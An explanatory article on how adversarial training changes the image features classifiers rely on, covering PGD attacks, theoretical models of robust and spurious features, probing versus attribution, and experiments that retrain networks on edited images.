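# Which Features Image Classifiers Rely On After Adversarial Training, and How Probing and Attribution Can Show It

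## Adversarial training and what it means to rely on a feature

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each picture in the way that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier learns to give the right label anyway. Researchers developed the method for security, but a classifier trained this way also relies on different properties of a picture than one trained on unaltered pictures. Several kinds of experiment have been used to study these properties, but they do not all measure the same thing.

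### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers. A typical input has 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which makes 150,528 numbers in total. The network passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes, including "golden retriever" and "container ship". The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

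The usual training loss for an image is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when the probability is small. The training algorithm computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this for many passes through the data. This procedure doesn't specify which properties of the image the network should use. The network can lower the loss by using an animal's outline, its fur, the colour of the ground under it, or a pattern too faint for people to notice.

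The same calculus can be applied to the pixels, by holding the weights fixed, computing how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly, and changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The result is often an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to a person but that the network labels incorrectly. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pig photograph that an ImageNet network labels correctly at first, but labels "airliner" after someone adds an imperceptible pattern.

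### The training objective

Standard training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image from the data D, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, and δ the perturbation, with one number for each pixel value. The inner maximum is an attack that finds, among all perturbations no larger than the budget ε, the one that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. A network with a worst-case loss close to zero would withstand every perturbation within the budget, including those from attacks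 not yet invented, but actual networks fall well short of this.

The budget has to be stated with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a 224-pixel image, an ℓ2 budget of 3 lets the attacker shift every value by about 0.008, or two of the 255 steps image files usually use for brightness. It also lets the attacker turn three black pixels white and leave the rest of the image unchanged. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 rules out the white pixels but permits a shift of four steps in every value at once, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6. Each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids, so accuracies measured under the two are not directly comparable.

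Salman and colleagues use a toy example to show why the training objective should affect which features a classifier uses. In the example, an image's class depends on one pixel, which is 0 for one class and some small value for the other. Standard training can exploit that pixel however small the value is. If the attacker's budget exceeds the value, the attacker can overwrite the pixel, so adversarial training removes any advantage in using it. Real photographs are more complicated, but adversarial training similarly favours robust features, which are those that still predict the class after the worst change the budget allows.

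### Projected gradient descent

For a deep network no formula gives the inner maximum, so training approximates it with a search called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, used typical settings: an ℓ2 budget of 3, a step size of 0.5 and 7 steps. They trained with a software library named robustness, and its documentation page *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* prints the code for the ℓ2 attack. For one image it amounts to this:

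1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the derivative of that loss with respect to each pixel value. Together these derivatives form the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Rescale the gradient to length 1, multiply it by 0.5 and add it to the image.
4. Measure the distance from the original image. If it exceeds 3, shrink the whole perturbation until its length is exactly 3. This is the projection.
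5. Reset any pixel value below 0 or above 1 to the nearer limit.
6. Start again from the altered image, until seven steps are complete.

Seven steps of 0.5 cover 3.5 in a straight line, so the search can reach the edge of the budget with one step to spare. If the path bends, it may stop short of the edge. The training algorithm then updates the weights using the altered image and the original label. With seven attack steps for every update, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. (The attack's name includes "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack uses only the sign of each derivative, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, and the projection limits the change to each value separately.

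Mądry and colleagues tested whether this crude search comes close to the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, taken from a set of handwritten digits and a set of small photographs. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, since any number of restarts could miss a rare perturbation with a much higher loss. Accuracy under attack is therefore always an upper bound on true robustness.

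A longer attack lowers the measured accuracy slightly. The project page for the same library, MadryLab's *robustness*, lists a ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network) adversarially trained at budget 3, with 35.16% accuracy under a 20-step attack and 35.09% under a 100-step one. Chen and colleagues report 36.11% under their seven-step attack for what is very probably the same network, since the clean accuracies agree to the second decimal. The seven-step attack therefore overstates the network's accuracy under attack by about one percentage point.

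### The price in accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of three architectures on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The test attack had the same settings as the training attack.

| Network | Clean images, standard | Clean images, robust | Attacked images, standard | Attacked images, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52% | 39.83% | 0.18% | 22.27% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78% | 43.57% | 0.08% | 31.23% |
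| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 57.90% | 0.35% | 36.11% |

The robust ResNet-50 is 18 percentage points less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs, but it classifies about a third of attacked images correctly, while the standard network gets almost none right. The robust network still misclassifies most attacked images, so it is robust only by comparison. MadryLab reports that the standard network's accuracy falls to about 3% at an attack budget of only 0.5, well below the full budget.

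Accuracy falls further as the attack budget used in training grows. In the models of Salman and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained without attacks reaches 75.80%, compared with 74.14% when trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, 70.43% at 1, 62.83% at 3 and 56.13% at 5. The figure at budget 3 is about five points higher than Chen and colleagues report for the same architecture, perhaps because Salman and colleagues trained against a shorter attack of three steps. Larger networks lose less accuracy. A ResNet-50 four times as wide drops from 77.91% to 69.67% at budget 3.

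Newer architectures have further reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four high-performing robust ImageNet models. The best of them, a large transformer called Swin-L, reaches 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on a sample of 1,000 images. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the 2020 ResNet-50 with standard training. Robust models are still less accurate than standard models of the same architecture. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with published accuracies for the same architectures after standard training, and found the robust ones 8.52 points lower on average. The newest models on that leaderboard date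 from 2024.

These percentages don't identify the properties of a picture that a network relies on, and two networks can pass the same robustness test while relying on different ones. Reznik and colleagues looked for such cases. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each optimised so that two robust classifiers would confidently give it different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched individual choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority vote of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Part of this result follows from the design, because two classifiers that disagree about every picture cannot both match a person's choice, so their average has to be near 50%. One of the four could still have matched people clearly more often than the others, but none did. Seventeen other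 robust models that were not used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Present, used, highlighted

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cow in a meadow "cow". Asking what the grass had to do with it could mean at least three things: whether the network contains information about the grass, whether the prediction depends on the grass, or whether an explanation method highlights the grass. People who write about interpretability often confuse these questions, but each needs its own test.

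A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's hidden activations, tests whether a feature is present in them. To test for grass, researchers can record one layer's activations on many photographs with and without grass, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart from those activations alone. If it succeeds on new photographs, the layer carries information about grass. Salman and colleagues used essentially this procedure for another purpose. They froze ImageNet networks and trained a single linear layer on the last activations before the class scores to classify images from twelve other datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten broad categories, the linear layer reached 95.50% accuracy with robust networks and 81.29% with standard ones. So a linear layer can extract more information about those ten categories from the robust networks' activations. This design cannot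 show whether the same networks' ImageNet predictions depend on that information.

Testing whether the prediction depends on the grass requires changing the grass while keeping the cow, for example by pasting the cow onto sand and measuring how far the "cow" score falls. The size of the fall is the network's reliance on grass, although the pasted cow's odd edges or unfamiliar setting could each lower the score on their own. Ablation instead intervenes inside the network. It sets a unit (one channel or neuron of a hidden layer) to zero or to its average value and measures how the output changes.

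Attribution maps highlight parts of an image by giving each pixel a score meant to express how much it mattered to one prediction. The simplest such map is the input gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value. The second step of the PGD attack computes the same kind of derivative, but for the loss instead of the class score. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, note that gradient maps of standard networks are often noisy and that adversarial training makes them sparser, which is much of their appeal. But a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, so it may not show how the score would change if the grass were removed. The extreme case is a linear classifier, whose score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels. Its gradient is the same list of weights for every image,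 so its map would be the same for a meadow and a car park.

In the cow example, the grass can be present in the network, highlighted by the gradient map or used by the classifier without having all three properties. In one classifier, a probe easily detects the grass and the gradient map is bright all over the meadow, but pasting the cow onto sand leaves the score unchanged, so the grass isn't used. The map is bright because neighbouring pixels have large derivatives of opposite sign, which cancel when the whole area changes. In another classifier, greenery adds min(g, 1) to the "cow" score, where g is the amount of green. In a lush meadow, g might be 5. A small change in g then has no effect, so the derivative is zero and the map leaves the grass dark, even though removing all the grass would lower the score by 1. The only inference that holds in general is that a feature the network uses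 is present in it. If changing the grass changes the output, information about the grass must have passed through the layers in between, even if a simple probe can't detect it.

Probes and attempts to reconstruct an image from its activations give evidence about whether a feature is present in a network. Tests on altered images give evidence about whether the network as a whole uses the feature. Ablation gives evidence about whether the network uses a particular unit, and linking that unit to a feature also requires establishing what the unit responds to. An attribution map shows which pixels a method highlights, and it becomes evidence about use only if removing those pixels is shown to change the output more than removing others. Mathematical models derive which features a network should use under certain assumptions about the data. Training a new network on edited images tests whether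 a feature is enough to learn the task from, but not how far the original network depends on it.

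## What simple mathematical models predict

### Defining robust and non-robust features

The definitions of robust and non-robust features that much later work uses come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and count as a feature any function f that turns an image into a single number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale every feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Two averages then describe it:

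$$U(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big],\qquad R(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

When the classes are equally common, U is the ordinary correlation between feature and label. R is the correlation that remains after an attacker changes every image, within the budget ε, in the way that reduces it most. A feature is useful if U is positive and robust if R is positive too. A useful but non-robust feature has a U clearly above zero and a negative R, so the attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Standard training encourages a classifier to use any feature with a positive U, regardless of R. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the definitions to many classes, where a feature for one class is non-robust if the perturbation makes it correlate with another class instead.

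The definitions cover some cases that few people would call non-robust features. One example is the sum of a robust feature and a large, easily altered quantity unrelated to the class. The sum still correlates with the label, but an attacker can flip it by changing the unrelated quantity, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though all its information about the class comes from the robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues point this out and argue that their experiments rule out such combinations as the explanation for their results. They also accept that some adversarial examples may exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate kind.

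### Many weak features and one strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a mathematical model in which standard and adversarial training produce classifiers that rely on different features. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

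Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.02y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An ℓ∞ attack of size 2η = 0.04 is small compared with the weak features' natural spread of 1, but it can shift all of them at once, moving their mean from 0.02y to −0.02y. Their average then has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. The same attack can only reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.96, so its sign is still right 95% of the time.

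Under Ilyas and colleagues' definitions, the strong feature has U = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and R = 0.86, and a weak feature has U = 0.02 and R = −0.02. The average of the weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has U = 0.89 and R = −0.89. The average is right more often than the strong feature but has a slightly lower U, because U measures correlation rather than accuracy.

Adversarial training drops the weak features because putting weight on them helps the attacker more than the classifier. Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum of the features. The attacker can then lower the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds noise and raises that score by only 0.02 on average, but it lets the attacker subtract 0.04. The best weight on every weak feature is therefore exactly zero for any convex loss that falls as the correct class's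 score rises, such as the logistic or hinge loss. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.90 on average and also lets the attacker subtract 0.04, so the classifier keeps using that feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, when the weak features are somewhat stronger (η at least 4/√d, or 0.04 in this example). With standard training, the classifier is more than 99% accurate on unperturbed inputs and less than 1% accurate under attack. With adversarial training, its accuracy is p in both cases.

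No classifier can avoid this trade-off. After the attack, an input from class +1 usually has a strong feature of about +1 and weak features that look like those of class −1. In unperturbed data, the same combination appears when the true class is −1 and the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with high clean accuracy has to predict −1 for these unperturbed inputs, so it also predicts −1 for the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common (0.95/0.05). Tsipras and colleagues prove that with p = 0.95, accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier that is right on 99% of unperturbed inputs can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked ones, regardless of the amount of training data. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) likewise attributes the trade-off in a linear case entirely to the non-robust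 features.

Tsipras and colleagues compared the model's predictions with linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The standard classifier used pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels made it more accurate but less robust. These results match the predictions, but the setting was chosen because linear classifiers work well there.

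Which feature is robust depends on the norm. An ℓ2 attacker needs a perturbation of size 4 to shift 10,000 features by 0.04 each, but only slightly more than 1 to overturn the strong feature. The table follows from the model's definition, and its last row shows the classifier with the best clean accuracy, which combines all the features.

| Classifier | Unperturbed | ℓ∞ attack, 0.04 | ℓ2 attack, 1.01 |
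|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 84% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Best combination for clean data | 99.2% | 9% | 91% |

Against the ℓ2 attack, the 10,000 weak features together are much more robust than the strong one. The prediction that adversarial training removes faint, widespread patterns therefore applies to ℓ∞ budgets but not ℓ2 ones, at least in this model.

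### Core and spurious features

The strong feature in the model of Tsipras and colleagues need not be part of the object. It could be the background, if the background matched the class in 95% of photographs. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) conclude in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can favour features that do not belong to the object.

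The model is linear regression, so the target Y is a number rather than a class. The inputs X follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The target is a weighted sum of the core features plus independent normal noise, with true weights θ* and noise variance σ_w². Spurious features correlate with the core ones but have a true weight of zero. With unlimited data, standard training recovers θ* exactly and ignores the spurious features, since they add no information about Y once the core features are known.

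Moayeri and colleagues show that the adversarial loss, here the expected squared error after the worst perturbation, equals

$$L(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma^2+\big(c_1\,\sigma+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \sigma^2=(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*)+\sigma_w^2$$

Here θ is the vector of the model's weights, and σ² is the model's mean squared error on unperturbed data. The constants are c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The subscript q marks the dual of the attack's norm and satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, where p now denotes the attack's norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

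To derive the loss above, let r be the prediction error on one input before the attack. An attacker with budget ε can change a weighted sum by at most ε‖θ‖_q. The most damaging change pushes the error further from zero by that full amount, so the squared error becomes (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)². Because r is normal with variance σ², the average of r² is σ² and the average of |r| is c₁σ. Expanding the square, averaging and regrouping the terms gives the loss. The attack therefore acts as a penalty on large weights, and the norm determines which weights are penalized least.

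### One core feature and one spurious feature

Moayeri and colleagues study the formula through simulations, but with two features it can be solved by hand. Let the core feature have variance 1 and true weight 1. Let the spurious feature have correlation ρ > 0 with the core feature and standard deviation s, its scale. If the model gives them weights a and b, its error on unperturbed data is

$$\sigma^2=(1-a)^2-2\rho s\,(1-a)\,b+s^2b^2+\sigma_w^2$$

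If b is fixed at 0 and the budget is small enough, the best core weight a is positive, but the penalty pulls it below 1. The core feature then leaves some of the target unexplained, and the spurious feature can explain part of what remains. From this point, increasing a lowers σ² at the rate 2(1 − a), and increasing b from zero lowers it at the rate 2ρs(1 − a), which is ρs times as fast.

Under an ℓ2 attack, the penalty depends on √(a² + b²), whose slope with respect to b is zero at b = 0. With a = 0.8, raising b from 0 to 0.01 increases the norm by only about 0.00006. A small enough spurious weight therefore brings a gain that outweighs the added penalty, so the best solution always has b > 0, however weak the correlation.

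Under an ℓ∞ attack the penalty depends on |a| + |b|, so a unit of weight adds the same penalty on either feature. When b = 0 and a is at its best value, the benefit of slightly more core weight equals the added penalty. Spurious weight brings ρs times that benefit for the same penalty, so adding it lowers the loss only if ρs is greater than 1. With ρ = 0.5, the scale of the spurious feature must exceed 2, twice that of the core feature. Because the loss is convex, checking this condition at b = 0 is enough to determine whether the minimum puts weight on the spurious feature.

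Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.5, s = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the attack budget is 0.7. Training against the ℓ2 attack gives weights of about 0.81 on the core feature and 0.08 on the spurious one, while training against the ℓ∞ attack gives 0.87 and 0. If ρ then changes to −0.5, the ℓ2-trained model's mean squared error on unperturbed data rises from 0.037 to 0.068, while the ℓ∞-trained model's stays at 0.027.

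The simulations of Moayeri and colleagues, with two core and three spurious features, show the same pattern. Reliance on spurious features, measured as their share of the squared weights, rose with the budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model did not rely on spurious features until the team increased the scale of those features. When the team disrupted the correlations, models trained on all features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones. Their explanation is that an ℓ2 attacker must divide a limited budget among the features, so using more features weakens the attack on each one. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by the full amount at once, so adding features does not dilute the attack.

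### How the two models fit together

Tsipras and colleagues predict that adversarial training removes some of the features a classifier relies on, and Moayeri and colleagues predict that it can add others. These predictions are compatible because the first model distinguishes features by how much the attacker can change them, and the second by whether they belong to the object. For example, a large, steady background can be both robust (hard for the attacker to change) and spurious (not part of the object).

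The ℓ∞ results for both models follow from the same rule. An ℓ∞ attacker can do the same damage per unit of weight on any feature, so adversarial training puts weight where it explains the most of what is still unexplained. The weak features in the first model contribute less than the attacker can take away. A spurious feature in the second model gets weight only if its scale makes up for its imperfect correlation. The two models differ under standard training, which uses the weak features because each carries a little independent information but ignores the spurious feature because the core feature already contains everything it could add.

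Adversarial training should make image classifiers rely less on patterns that small pixel changes can overwrite, but it won't necessarily make them rely on the object instead of the background. Training with an ℓ2 budget should increase reliance on backgrounds more consistently than training with an ℓ∞ budget, whose effect depends on the scale of the features. Moayeri and colleagues use this dependence on scale to explain mixed results for their ℓ∞-trained image networks, but they conjecture the scales rather than measuring them.

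A linear model leaves out much of an image network's behaviour. Its features are single numbers that the attacker changes one by one, while a background such as grass covers thousands of pixels and has no single scale. Without adversarial training, the linear model also puts no weight on spurious features, although standard image networks do use backgrounds. Finite data and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) are one reason a model can rely on spurious features even without an attacker. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) derives how that reliance depends on the strength of the penalty and the covariance of the data.

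The linear model also leaves out the fact that some features are easier to learn than others. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that, under standard training, simple spurious features slow the learning of harder core ones, and that networks retain the spurious features in their hidden layers even after learning the core ones well. In a linear model, every feature is available from the start, and training only sets its weight. Assuming normally distributed data is a less serious limitation, since it mainly supplies the constant c₁, but it also excludes features that are absent from most images and strong in a few.

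### Networks that learn their own features

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analyse such rare features in a network with one hidden layer. Each input in their model is a sum of about k patterns from a dictionary of d patterns, plus noise, with k much smaller than d. The class depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths.

A linear classifier uses all d patterns, so an attacker can change its prediction by adding a trace of each, with a total ℓ2 length of about 1/√d. Unlike a linear classifier, one whose hidden units have thresholds can ignore these traces and withstand perturbations of length almost 1/√k. Ignoring constants, the two lengths are 0.001 and 0.1 for d = 1,000,000 and k = 100. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, under suitably small ℓ∞ attacks, linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials do essentially no better than guessing.

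Standard training finds a solution close to the robust one. Many hidden units learn mostly one pattern, plus a faint blend of all the others, each with a weight of roughly k/d relative to the main pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call this blend a dense mixture. Gradient descent builds it up because its direction correlates slightly with the label at every step. An ordinary image contains few patterns and barely activates the blend, so training on clean images doesn't remove it. But a perturbation along the blend contains all the patterns at once, and their small effects add up. As a result, the network reaches nearly perfect accuracy on clean data and nearly zero under attack, even with unlimited training examples.

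Adversarial training then removes the dense mixtures, a process the paper calls feature purification. The paper proves that accuracy under attack becomes nearly perfect while the weights change by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as d grows. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 with standard training had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. After adversarial training the figures were above 65% and 42%, and most hidden units still pointed in nearly the same direction as before.

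That similarity arises partly because adversarial training started from the finished standard network. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the comparison would be very hard if adversarial training started from random weights, and report that starting from a trained network does not reduce performance in practice. Their proof also fixes the output weights and raises the hidden units' thresholds on a preset schedule, so it does not describe how deep networks are usually trained.

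Learned features also interfere with each other in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) finds that adversarial training reduces the number of features per dimension in toy models. Some robust models were more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the number of features does not fully explain robustness. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) hypothesizes from experiments, without a proof, that adversarial training drops non-robust features because an attacker can flip them and because they interfere with the features that remain.

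Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, give a different account of what changes. They divide an image into patches, a few of which contain a strong, robust feature of the class, while many contain a weak, non-robust one. The network has two layers and an activation function that is cubic for small inputs, so early in training, how fast it learns a feature depends on the sum of that feature's cubed strengths over all patches.

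The simulation uses 16 patches. One holds a robust feature of strength 2, and the other 15 each hold a non-robust feature of strength 1. The cubed strengths sum to 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the network initially learns the non-robust feature faster. The gap widens because learning also speeds up as more of a feature is learned. By the time standard training has fitted the labels, the network has learned little of the robust feature.

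Adversarial training in the simulation uses a budget of 1.2, enough to erase a non-robust feature of strength 1 but not a robust one of strength 2. At first, much as in standard training, the network learns mostly non-robust features and reaches perfect clean accuracy but zero accuracy under attack. As these features grow, the attack on them becomes stronger until it cancels their signal, and their growth stalls. The robust feature continues to grow because the attack can reduce its strength from 2 to no lower than 0.8. Accuracy under attack begins to rise after about 150 passes through the data.

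Li and Li prove that both kinds of training end as the simulation suggests, but their proof covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack, not multi-step PGD. They found the same pattern on three real image datasets, but they defined robust and non-robust features using networks already trained with and without attacks, so the definitions build in part of the difference they were meant to confirm. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to training in which a robust network (the teacher) supplies the targets for a second network (the student), and uses it to explain why a very robust teacher can fail to make its student robust.

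The two theories differ on how much of the robust features a standard network learns. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, it already contains most of each robust feature, and adversarial training removes a small contamination. In the model of Li and Li, it has hardly learned the robust features, so adversarial training must build them. These results depend on different assumptions about the data. Allen-Zhu and Li assume there is no separate non-robust feature that the network could use to fit the labels first, while Li and Li assume such a feature is abundant. Real photographs may contain both situations, so we cannot tell from the proofs alone how much of a robust network's feature set is new.

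## Training new networks on images edited to keep or remove robust features

Ilyas and colleagues looked for robust and non-robust features in real photographs by editing training sets, mainly CIFAR-10, in two ways. If the first edit removes the non-robust features, standard training on the edited images should produce a fairly robust network. If the second leaves only non-robust features to indicate the right class, standard training should still produce a network that works on ordinary photographs.

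### Images rebuilt from a network's activations

The first experiment copies into each new image only what a robust network registers about an old one:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Run a training image with label y through it and record the last activations before the class scores.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
4. Change the second image's pixels by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps of length 0.1, to bring its activations close to the recorded ones. The total change has no limit.
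5. Store the result with the label y.
6. Repeat this for every training image, train a new network on the stored images in the standard way, and test it on the original test images.

Features that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the starting image. Because that image is random, they carry no information about y. This assumes that gradient descent leaves the ignored features unchanged, which the team could not check directly. As a control for this robust dataset, they built a non-robust dataset from the activations of a standard network. Its images mostly look like their random starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person. The team also made versions of both datasets that start from random noise.

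| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust dataset from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

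Standard training on the robust dataset makes a network somewhat robust, but much less so than adversarial training does. Part of this gap comes from the mismatch between rebuilt and ordinary images. At an attack budget of 0.25, one of these networks correctly classified 77.33% of attacked training images, 62.49% of attacked test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% of attacked ordinary test images.

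Later tests found less robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made their own robust dataset, trained a network on it, and attacked the network with AutoAttack. It kept about 19% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 12.37% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Without random flips and crops during training, these figures fell to 8.24% and 4.27%, so the edited images alone do not account for the robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 61.6% accuracy, while training on the robust dataset gave 2.0%. This test is much harder because its budget allows changes to a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the largest budget in the table.

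### Adversarial examples with the wrong label

The second experiment starts from a standard network. For each training image, the team chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to lower the network's loss for that class, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, this budget changes each pixel value by about two brightness steps out of 255. They labeled each perturbed image with its target class, trained a new network on these images in the standard way, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

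In one version the target class was random, and in the other it was always the next class in a fixed order, so the target for every aeroplane was "automobile". The paper also uses Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird", with a budget of 3. The paper's tables give only clean accuracy for these networks.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
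|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more informative, because a network that had learned to recognise aeroplanes by their wings would call them automobiles and get every test aeroplane wrong. The new network labelled 43.7% of test images correctly, so it must have learned from the faint perturbations. For 16.2% of test images, it gave the next-class answer, which is what it would have learned from the visible objects.

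A control experiment supports this reading. Perturbations from a robust network contained little non-robust signal, because such a small change rarely alters a robust network's prediction. The new network then predicted the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the next-class label for 65.5%.

### What retraining shows about the original network

Ilyas and colleagues infer from these results that standard networks use non-robust features, that adversarial examples work by altering those features, and that adversarial training prevents a network from using them. But the reported accuracies are those of new networks trained on the edited images, and the original network was used only to edit the images.

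In the relabelling experiment, PGD computed each perturbation to change the original network's output. The new network's accuracy shows that these perturbations contain patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs. But each perturbation mixes many patterns, and the ones that predict the class may not be the ones that changed the original network's output. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of the original network's 95.3% accuracy depends on the predictive patterns. Measuring that would require removing them from test images and running the original network again.

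The rebuilt images are less closely tied to the features the robust network uses to choose a class. A ResNet-50 computes its ten CIFAR-10 class scores as weighted sums of the 2,048 activations just before them. Rebuilding an image to match all 2,048 activations can therefore preserve information that the robust network contains but never uses for that choice.

### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

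In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters who had been sceptical, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling result, and that nobody reported a failed replication.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, then built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random starting weights. Each attack step moved the image towards the target class for the first network while keeping it in its true class for the other ten. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1%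 for ordinary PGD examples on the fresh network.

Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. His ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times the original one.

| Perturbation | Correct label | Next-class label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

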